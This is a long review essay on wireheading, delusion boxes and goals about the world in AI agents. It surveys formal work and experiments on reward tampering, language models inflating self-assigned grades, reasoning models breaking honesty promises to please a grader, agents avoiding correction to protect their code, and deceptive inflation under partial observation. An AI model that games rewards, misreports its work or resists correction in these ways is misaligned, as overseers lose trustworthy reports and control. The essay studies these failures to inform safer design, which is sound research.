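|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next $m$, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | the next $m$, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the one $m$ steps ahead |

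The reward-seeker has the simplest choice. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it yields 1 whenever the box exists. Not trying it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The second term is generous to honest work, since it assumes that in a world without a box the agent would earn the maximum. The agent will certainly use the box once

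$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad \text{that is, once} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.77, as in the apricot example, the threshold is $1/1.23$, or about 0.81. If it yields 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. An agent with a higher $r$ needs to be surer that the box exists, but as long as $r$ is below 1, some level of confidence short of certainty is enough. The agent may also switch at a lower confidence. If honest work yields 0.77 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt yields nothing, the agent switches at 0.77.

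The goal-seeker values its goal half as much for each step it takes to reach it, so it may use the box even when the box probably doesn't exist. Suppose its goal is to receive one frame that shows an apricot. Fetching the fruit takes five actions, so doing that is worth at most $2^{-5}$. Programming the box to produce the frame takes one step and is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-1}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-4}$, or one in sixteen. In general, if the shortest string of percepts that meets the goal has length $k$ and reaching the goal without the box takes $l$ actions, the threshold is $2^{k-l}$.

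Ring and Orseau define the agent's goal as a function of its percepts, so a fake frame from the box satisfies the goal as fully as an identical real one. Their argument doesn't cover an agent whose goal refers to the states in its model of the world.

For the prediction-seeker, the argument depends on how many errors it must make to learn something. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it identifies the program $q$ that runs its world. Suppose $q$ has prior weight $2^{-1000}$, while all the programs with a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$. The agent then needs about a thousand errors to identify $q$, but only about twenty to learn that its world contains a delusion box. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to output a predictable sequence and never make another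 error.

The knowledge-seeker has the opposite goal. It gains utility from percepts that rule out many of the programs still consistent with its history. If it has the box print a fixed sequence, every world with a box produces the same percepts, so they rule out none of those worlds, and $\rho(h)$ can't fall below the combined weight of those worlds. Percepts from the inner environment can lower $\rho(h)$ towards the weight of the single true program, which is much smaller. The agent therefore leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything from percepts it chose itself.

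Among the agents that use the box, the reward-seeker loses the least information about the world, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the percept unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the percepts themselves, so they can no longer observe the world.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they give full proofs only where they can. Their result for the knowledge-seeker is the least complete. They argue only that a version of the agent that already knows the true environment "will not consistently use the delusion box", and they expect the learning version to eventually behave the same way. They also assume that every possible environment is a deterministic program. A noisy world raises separate problems for an agent that looks for surprises.

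They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems too strong. The knowledge-seeker keeps observing the world, but its goal doesn't depend on whether there is an apricot on the plate, and it would take the room apart to learn more about it.

### Agents that the environment can rewrite

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can stop them from choosing their actions as before. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An external device runs whatever code is there, so a change to the code changes how the agent behaves from then on.

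For comparison, the paper defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It then considers a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The box can still pass on information about the inner environment while changing the reward.

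The reward-seeker sets its own reward to 1 as long as its code is intact. If the environment turns it into the simpleton, the reward is 0. The survival agent's utility is also 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so the two agents choose the same actions. This equivalence holds for the versions that know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the learning versions to behave similarly.

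The reasoning doesn't depend much on the details that make the special case convenient, particularly the simpleton's guaranteed reward of 0. Once the photograph is in front of the lens, the plate has no effect on the apricot agent's score. Only events that remove the photograph or stop the agent from putting it back still threaten the score. An agent that plans ahead would therefore care about the people in the room, but only because they might interfere.

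The goal of survival can limit what an agent learns. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent has enough evidence of this, it never takes the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes safe.

The agents that blind themselves find it harder to avoid being rewritten. The prediction-seeker needs information about the world to protect itself, but it risks a wrong prediction every time it looks. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could hide, remove threats or negotiate with its environment. It might instead pursue its goal without the box, if that were less dangerous.

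The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it needs the code to choose informative actions. But it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't by itself give it new information.

### Agents that learn to settle for less

Ring and Orseau's agents are perfect planners, so they do whatever scores best. A real learning algorithm can also go wrong when wireheading doesn't score best.

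Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tests this with a reward that no agent can collect without limit. The main task is a small grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays nearly 1 if the agent is quick. The agent also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive is

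$$D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

and at each step the agent receives $D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$, the amount by which its drive fell.

When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final one. The starting drive is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, so relief can add at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer then gives the agent an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. The action carries no penalty, but the cap still applies, so an agent that only presses the reset can't collect more than 0.75 per episode. An agent that also solves the task can collect much more. On 200 sample layouts, Metoyer finds that the best routes that solve the task return at least 1.462, even after discounting later rewards, and include one or two resets on the way to the goal.

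The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. They solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

The agents had failed to learn the task, and occasional presses of the reset button kept their needs low while they wandered about. Metoyer's records don't quite fit the explanation that they became addicted to the button. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on about 14 per cent of steps. In the two groups whose needs grew slowly, the typical agent pressed it less often than that, on 6 and 10 per cent of steps. In the two groups whose needs grew faster, it did so on 27 and 19 per cent. All four groups' choices remained close to random overall.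 The agents picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door, and their average return was around 0.7 when Metoyer replayed them on the sample layouts.

Metoyer's explanation is that an agent acting at random already gets most of the available relief, because it hits the reset about 91 times in a full episode. It gets relief constantly and the goal reward hardly ever, so the learning updates mostly adjust when it presses the reset. He presents this as an untested hypothesis.

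In one setting, agents with the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the relief signal without the reset raised that to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. So the signal helped until the agent could trigger it directly. Penalizing each press also helped. Agents solved 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing at 0.1 and solve only about 3.

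The experiment shows that capping a reward, even when the cap makes wireheading a bad strategy, doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the good strategy. It doesn't support the claim that capable agents prefer to wirehead, since these agents earned less than half of the reward available to them. It covers only two small tasks and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for agents whose behaviour stayed nearly random.

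Africa and Ting study a case where manipulation earns the highest reward. They train two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews are positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an external check of the answer determines the reward. In the second, the model also grades its own answer, but its grade doesn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade is the reward.

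On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was around 0.05. With external rewards alone, accuracy was around 0.20. Another model had the same instructions and also graded itself, but its grades did not affect its reward. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 for the model that set its own reward. So the models were already overconfident about their summaries, and rewarding high grades made this considerably worse.

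The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. A simpler explanation may be that tasks with low accuracy leave more room for inflation, since a model that always gives itself full marks, for whatever reason, has a gap of 1 minus its accuracy.

When the grade was the reward, the answer had no effect on the reward, so training did not encourage good answers. This makes it more surprising that Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The experiment shows that models learn an easy manipulation through ordinary training when one is available from the start. But the training rewarded high grades directly, so a model could learn to print a high number without any concept of reward.

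### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks it?

That distinction is at the centre of a dispute about what Ring and Orseau's results mean for trained systems. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward will probably not have reward as its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if, given a choice like the one the photograph offers, it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

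His argument starts from what reward does in the algorithms he has in mind, which include PPO. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used. If the policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, then after the agent takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, the algorithm changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

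where $b$ is a running average of past rewards and $\eta$ sets the step size. An action that brought more reward than usual becomes more likely after similar histories. The reward $R$ appears in the rule that changes the policy, but the policy itself need not contain anything that represents or predicts it.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led it to pick up the rubbish, which was probably something about rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour. No thought about the button has ever been reinforced, so the robot will judge the idea of pressing it by what it already cares about. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish lying around, so it has a reason not to.

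Turner rejects the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, Turner replies, and people don't generally pursue it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. The toy problem with the apricots relies on the same ambiguity. It is meant to show that training can't ensure that the agent will want apricots, and Turner argues that training can't ensure that it will want reward either.

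Turner grants that AIXI would wirehead, because its formula explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that it resembles anything people will train. He disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that choose by calculating expected reward, not Ring and Orseau's reasoning about such agents. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question prompted by his essay, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's objection is strongest for systems that look ahead and pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, as AIXI does.

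Turner's argument also depends on when the agent first gets access to the button. If it presses the button by chance early in training, the update will make it press again. He proposes keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing it would do. Metoyer's agents and Africa and Ting's models could manipulate their rewards from the first step, so their results don't count against his claim.

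Language models pose a more serious problem because they learn about reward from text before anyone starts to reinforce them. Turner had argued that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a system's main motive. He withdraws that argument in a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the beginning if a model already has the concept. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

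In 2022, Turner himself also raised a reason to expect training to favor an interest in reward over other goals. If a system trains on solving mazes and writing sonnets, a habit that helps only with mazes is reinforced only on mazes, while an interest in reward helps with every task.

The evidence is hard to interpret because similar behaviour can have different motives. Language models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. In the follow-up, Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to raise the reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That counts against a strong tendency to tamper, but it doesn't show whether a model might choose its ordinary actions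 for the sake of reward. Turner says there is no experimental data on this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have since tried to measure that. They reason that if a model acts for the sake of its grader (the automated process that scores its answers), then changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing, and adopt the behaviour to please its users.

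They apply this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Results were similar for preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

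This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will be rewarded, which is more than Turner's 2022 essay would lead one to expect. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even if it wants a good grade only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. On their account, a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another, and they measured this mainly in coding. The promise test also gave the model no way to set its own grade, so even a model that sided with the grader every time might not hold up the photograph if given the chance.

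## Goals about a model of the world

The apricot agent holds up the photograph because its score depends on the final frame. Its designer can instead have it predict the state of the plate and choose the plan that, according to its model, is most likely to leave an apricot there. Fetching the fruit works with probability 0.8, so it scores 0.8. Holding up the photograph scores 0 because it leaves the plate empty, even though the agent expects a perfect frame. The camera's accuracy no longer affects the comparison.

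The agent can still look at the plate afterwards, but it can't expect to raise its score by looking. If it tries to fetch the fruit, the frame will show an apricot with probability 0.77. If the frame shows one, the agent's belief that an apricot is there rises to 0.76/0.77, or about 0.99, and if it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17. The probability-weighted average is 0.8 again. A frame that the agent knows to come from the photograph doesn't change its belief.

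In this remedy, the agent judges the future with its current utility function, and it applies that function to states of its model. Different people proposed these two changes, and neither is enough alone.

### Judging plans by the present utility function

Daniel Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that an agent should score predicted outcomes with its present utility function. Demski and Garrabrant explain his idea with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to break into it. If the agent instead uses the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan, breaking in scores badly, because the predicted outcome is a broken box and none of what the box was built to reward. Dewey called this kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser.

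Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the change in one line. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time. For an agent that plans at time $k$,

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In one example grid world, the designer wants the agent to move diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The mistake is corrected when the agent walks past the user. The agent can also change which objects are rewarded by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

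An agent that uses its present function has no such reason to flip the settings, but its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it foresees that meeting the user would turn it into a diamond collector, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its later choices, it makes no effort to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had already named the first kind of agent "realistic" and the second "ignorant". So Dewey's change can protect a designer's mistakes as firmly as it protects good goals, unless the agent also ignores how corrections will affect its later behaviour.

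It also doesn't solve the problem of the photograph. Dewey's utility function takes a history of actions and percepts, and one such function counts apricot frames. An agent that keeps this function forever still gets full utility from the photograph. Dewey pointed out that his definition fits every possible agent, because one can always write a function that gives 1 to histories in which the agent does what it was going to do anyway.

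Since the history includes actions, a utility function could penalise the photograph based on what the agent did. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task. Such a function gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In a version of their grid world, it rewards the agent for stepping up once, stepping right once and then standing still. But a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly.

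Dewey's main interest was an agent that has to learn its utility function. This agent gives each candidate $U$ a probability that depends on the history, and picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid a) \sum_U \Pr(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

*Value learners & wireheading* introduces this rule with a drone that can bring a sandwich to someone's home or office, and criticises the rule for still allowing behaviour much like wireheading. The agent's actions affect which history occurs, and so which $U$ it will find probable. If the drone takes every reply at face value and the office is easier to reach, it gains by prompting the person to say "office".

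Bayes' rule removes this incentive if the agent allows for its own influence on the reply. The average probability of each utility function is then the same whatever the agent does:

$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid a)\Pr(U \mid h) = \Pr(U) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Under some further assumptions, Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent can want to influence the person's replies only to make them more informative. It could still do this by interrogating the person. The designer also has to specify how replies relate to the true utility function, because the agent never observes that function and so can't learn the relation from data.

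### A utility function on hidden variables

The other change, scoring states of the model, comes from Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard noticed that he cares about his dogs in this way. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is pleased about the dogs as he pictures them rather than about the silence.

His agent first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history, with shorter programs favoured. It then considers each sequence $z$ of internal states that the program may have gone through, and averages their utilities:

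$$u(h) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z).$$

Hibbard tests this on an environment with three switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, except that the result is reversed one time in a hundred. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it can replace both readings with any values it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box. Its goal is to make one of its outputs equal to $r$.

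The agent has to learn the rules before it can apply its goal, so the designer describes the goal as matching the variable that neither reading shows. After a training period, the agent's model contains exactly one such variable. The agent can then work out $r$ from the last reading of $s$, and it is right every time while it keeps watching. If it covers its sensors, the random reversals accumulate unseen. After seventy steps, its best guess at $r$ would be right only about 72 per cent of the time, so it leaves the box alone.

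Hibbard says that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The agent in this example keeps watching only because of the reversals. He notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned the rules would place no extra value on watching. The method also can't work for an agent whose designer knows nothing about its environment, because the description has to match something the agent will learn. The description "John Smith is healthy" works only if the model comes to contain a John Smith and something recognisable as his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or goes on searching.

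### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues study a proposal closely related to Hibbard's, in which the reward function receives the agent's beliefs instead of its percepts. They analyse it with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each decision, reward and other variable, and arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable, as a means to reward, only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward, but such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason.

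For an agent that gets its reward from a camera, the worrying path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2,$$

where $A_1$ is an action, $O_2$ the next percept and $R_2$ the reward. The variable $\Theta^O_2$ describes how the percept relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Taping a picture over the lens changes it.

With belief-based rewards, the agent's predictive model turns percepts into a belief, and the reward function assigns reward based on that belief. This creates a new problem when the model changes, because two models can represent the same belief differently. One may record 90 per cent confidence that a plate holds an apricot as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the agent switches from the first model to the second while the reward function stays fixed, the function will reward it for believing the plate is empty. An agent that foresees this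 may try to keep its model unchanged, which could mean refusing to learn. An agent that plans as though its present model will guide all its future choices has no reason to interfere with later models, because its planning ignores any effect they could have on its reward.

The camera can still affect the reward, because the agent's beliefs depend on what the camera delivers. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem of faked percepts only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly and those beliefs represent progress on the task. Their grid world meets both conditions. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, but it starts with a clear view and can always restore it. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps it predict what it will see, so training for prediction encourages the model to track them.

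### A model with no photograph in it

Suppose instead that the apricot agent's model cannot represent the photograph, just as it had no state for wax. If someone holds the photograph in front of the lens, the agent's belief that an apricot is on the plate rises from 0.5 to 0.95, as it did with the wax fruit. The agent treats a second frame as independent evidence, so its belief rises to 0.997, even if the plate is empty the whole time.

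This agent won't plan to use the photograph at first, because its model doesn't predict that a piece of card can change the frame, but it can learn to. Suppose it happens to raise the card a few dozen times, and an apricot appears in the frame each time. In its model, only an apricot on the plate makes such frames likely, so the best explanation available to it is that raising the card almost always puts an apricot on the plate. Fetching the fruit works only 80 per cent of the time, so an agent whose goal is about apricots, as its model represents them, will now prefer the card.

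Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers this kind of case by arguing that bad models cause much simpler disasters. He imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head. He is right that a bad enough model will defeat any goal about the world. Still, the two mistakes differ in how an agent could discover them. Someone who examined the pistol would soon find that it doesn't behave like a hair dryer. The agent with the card already predicts its frames correctly, so training it to predict them better won't correct the mistake. It would have to do something that makes the two explanations predict different percepts, such as moving the camera to one side, and its goal gives it no reason to do that.

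### Why the labels favour the wrong concept

Even a perfect model of the world doesn't determine which of its variables the goal is about. The designer can't simply write "apricot" into a model that the agent learned itself. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares three ways of teaching the goal, using bridge-building as his example.

The simplest way to give an agent a goal about apricots is to train a classifier on its percepts to distinguish frames with apricots from frames without, but photographs of apricots fool the classifier. The designer can add those photographs to the training set with the label "no apricot", then do the same for images on screens and wax apricots. But the designer can't list every trick in advance, and the agent keeps learning after the classifier is fixed.

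Demski's next option is to train the classifier on states of the model instead. The agent learns its model only by predicting percepts, and a separate classifier learns which model states people labelled "apricot". A new trick should then fail because the predicted state contains no apricot. If the model changes, the designer can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

The weakness of specifying a goal with labelled examples is that the labels are also events in the world, and a good model includes them. The hypothesis that the goal means "a situation that people recorded for this training set and labelled as an apricot" fits every label by construction. The hypothesis "apricot" fits equally well if the labellers made no mistakes, and worse otherwise. Negative examples don't help, because the first hypothesis fits whatever label a person gives.

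A preference for simple hypotheses might lead a learner to "apricot" rather than to a description of the labelling process, but only until it has seen enough labels. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong. A learner that keeps to "apricot" has to treat the wrong labels as random errors, and recording where they fall takes about 81 bits for 1,000 labels and about 8,100 bits for 100,000. Describing the labelling process takes a fixed number of bits however many labels there are, so when labellers are imperfect, more data eventually favours the wrong concept.

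The remaining approach in Demski's essay has people judge the hypotheses themselves, for instance by classifying invented situations. If a person is asked about an apricot on a plate in a world with no people, they will say that it counts. Under the rival hypothesis it doesn't, because no one in that world labels anything, so the person's answer finally distinguishes the two hypotheses. Demski isn't sure exactly how this should work. People would have to understand the agent's hypotheses and the imaginary worlds it describes, which is hard if the agent's model is much richer than theirs.

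### Picking out a cause

In Yudkowsky's framing, the designer wants the agent to aim at one of the environmental causes of its percepts. On Arbital he suggests starting from the statistics of hidden causes and assuming that the environment has the structure of a known kind of causal model. The agent would first observe passively while some method uniquely identifies $E_1$, the variable for the apricot. It would then have to keep aiming at $E_1$ after gaining actions that can break the link between $E_1$ and the agent's percepts.

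He contrasts this with training an agent not to tamper. In his toy problem, the agent's range of action widens repeatedly, giving it easier ways to get the reward $R$ without delivering any fruit. The designer adds a signal $Q$ that means "that was a fake way of getting $R$". After several widenings, the designer switches $Q$ off and widens the range again. The agent passes if it ignores the new shortcuts and also uses its new powers to deliver apricots more effectively. The second requirement excludes an agent that has merely stopped learning. The agent must also become able to interfere with $Q$, or the test would contain one sensor that it can't fool.

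Yudkowsky thinks the tampering version is much closer to something people could try, but less likely to address the underlying problem. An agent might learn only to avoid its own tampering. If a stranger started tampering with the button, Yudkowsky would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal.

His proposal so far says what a method must achieve but doesn't supply one. One difficulty is that the passive phase contains a chain of variables that could each be the goal. The fruit reflects light, the light reaches the observer's eyes, and the observer forms a belief and then presses the button. If each link works perfectly during training, every variable in the chain has the same value as $E_1$, and no statistic can separate them. Imperfect links would show that the variables are distinct, but someone would still have to say which one is the goal.

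### Goals written in another model

The person who wants the apricot also has a model of the world, and the goal is defined in terms of that model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an ideal reasoner whose utility depends mostly on things it infers, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The problem is to specify which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to these things, and what "correspond" means.

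Something in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Someone can want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy him. Wentworth thinks "tree" is different because it picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that it can learn about other trees by studying one. He says a helper faces a dilemma because it may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in a better one.

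Observing a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want. People act on their estimates of the world, so their behaviour can't show how they would value the difference between an estimate and the truth. It also can't show how they value things that none of their choices affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) accepts that many different values can fit the same behaviour. It defines the objects of value as sets of possible worlds, so that "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all worlds in which the tower is there. This definition makes clear that the goal is about the world rather than anyone's estimate of it, but a helper would still need to work out which worlds in its own model belong to the set.

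A single agent has the same difficulty when it replaces its own model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms. De Blanc notes that a goal about percepts would avoid the problem, because the set of possible percepts doesn't change, but he rejects this solution because percepts are only a proxy for what the builders want.

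He proposes a translation $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s'$ of the new model, a probability for each state $s$ of the old one. The utility of a new state is then

$$U_1(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s).$$

A program searches for $\phi$ and a second translation in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each model best simulate the other. One model simulates the other well when it predicts the same percepts and the same effects of each action.

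De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, but it then discovers that there are five cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the translation mapped the ends to the ends, and the middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. If its goal had been the cell next to that end, the translation would give the new cell next to that end a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, which is less obviously right.

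The method is too slow for large models, and de Blanc himself calls it ad hoc. It also has the same problem with wax fruit. Suppose an old model has the states "apricot" and "empty", and a better one adds "wax apricot", which looks the same and responds the same way to every action the agent can take. The best translation maps both kinds of fruit to the old "apricot", so the translated goal values a wax apricot as much as a real one. The structure of the two models doesn't determine which kind the goal was about.

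Demski and Garrabrant find some reassurance in how people handle such changes. What people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain objects such as tables and chairs, so it survives even drastic revisions of physics. This helps the agent with the thermometer more than the agent with the wax, because learning about wax changes the high-level model itself.

### People who judge by what they can see

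Wentworth also describes a helper that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice killings the pictures leave out. The helper may conclude that people prefer atrocities to go unreported. The follow-up essay *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* adds that even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't fix this, because an option can look good to people without being good.

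The central example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people check on the diamond by video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a picture in front of the camera looks perfect to them. The AI's model may well represent the theft, so the problem is how to get that information out. One can train a "reporter" to answer questions from the model's internal state, using cases where people know the answer. A reporter that states what the model represents will fit those cases, but so will one that works out what a person watching the video would say. The two disagree only when the video fools people, which is when people can't supply a correct label. Any mistaken labels in the training data favour the reporter that imitates people. The report considers many training strategies and finds a possible failure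 for each.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse training on ratings from people who only partly observe the behaviour they rate. This training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the value people believe they are getting, instead of the true value $J$. If a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ has a lower true value than one that is best by $J$, its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ must be larger, because its believed value is at least as high. People must then either overestimate the first policy more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less. In the latter case the agent may be putting effort into making its good work visible, which they call overjustification. An apricot agent could turn the bruised side of the fruit away from the camera, or waste an hour photographing a good fruit from every angle.

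Knowing what the raters believed when they gave a rating can help a designer work out which true values would explain it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) analyse when a model of the raters' beliefs is enough to recover those values and what ambiguity remains. With this approach, the designer has to specify what the raters think they see instead of specifying apricots. That may be easier for a video of a plate than for a long piece of technical work.

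### The experience machine and the vat

All these proposals assume that wanting a state of the world is different from wanting the experience of it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known test of that assumption. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great novel, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You won't remember choosing to plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

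Refusing to plug into an experience machine is consistent with judging the future by your present model of the world and your present goals. You predict that your body would be in a tank and that you would not really write a novel, so you rate the plan lower, even though you also predict years of satisfaction. Hibbard gives the same kind of explanation for not taking up methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

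The usual objection is that people may simply prefer the life they are used to. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Close to half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. If contact with reality were all that mattered, we would expect nearly everyone to leave.

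The result weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't show that people care only about experience. A preference for the familiar can't explain why about half chose to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Those who stayed may also have been attached to the people and projects in their present lives, which is a preference about something other than pleasant feelings. Designing an agent with a goal about the world requires only that a preference about the world makes sense, not that most people share Nozick's reaction, and those who refuse the machine seem to have such a preference.

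Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) raises a harder question about what the goal refers to. He imagines brains that have always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all their experiences. When such a brain thinks "tree", Putnam argues, it isn't thinking about trees, because neither it nor anyone it has learned from has ever had causal contact with one. The word "tree" refers at most to something in the computer that regularly produces the brain's tree experiences.

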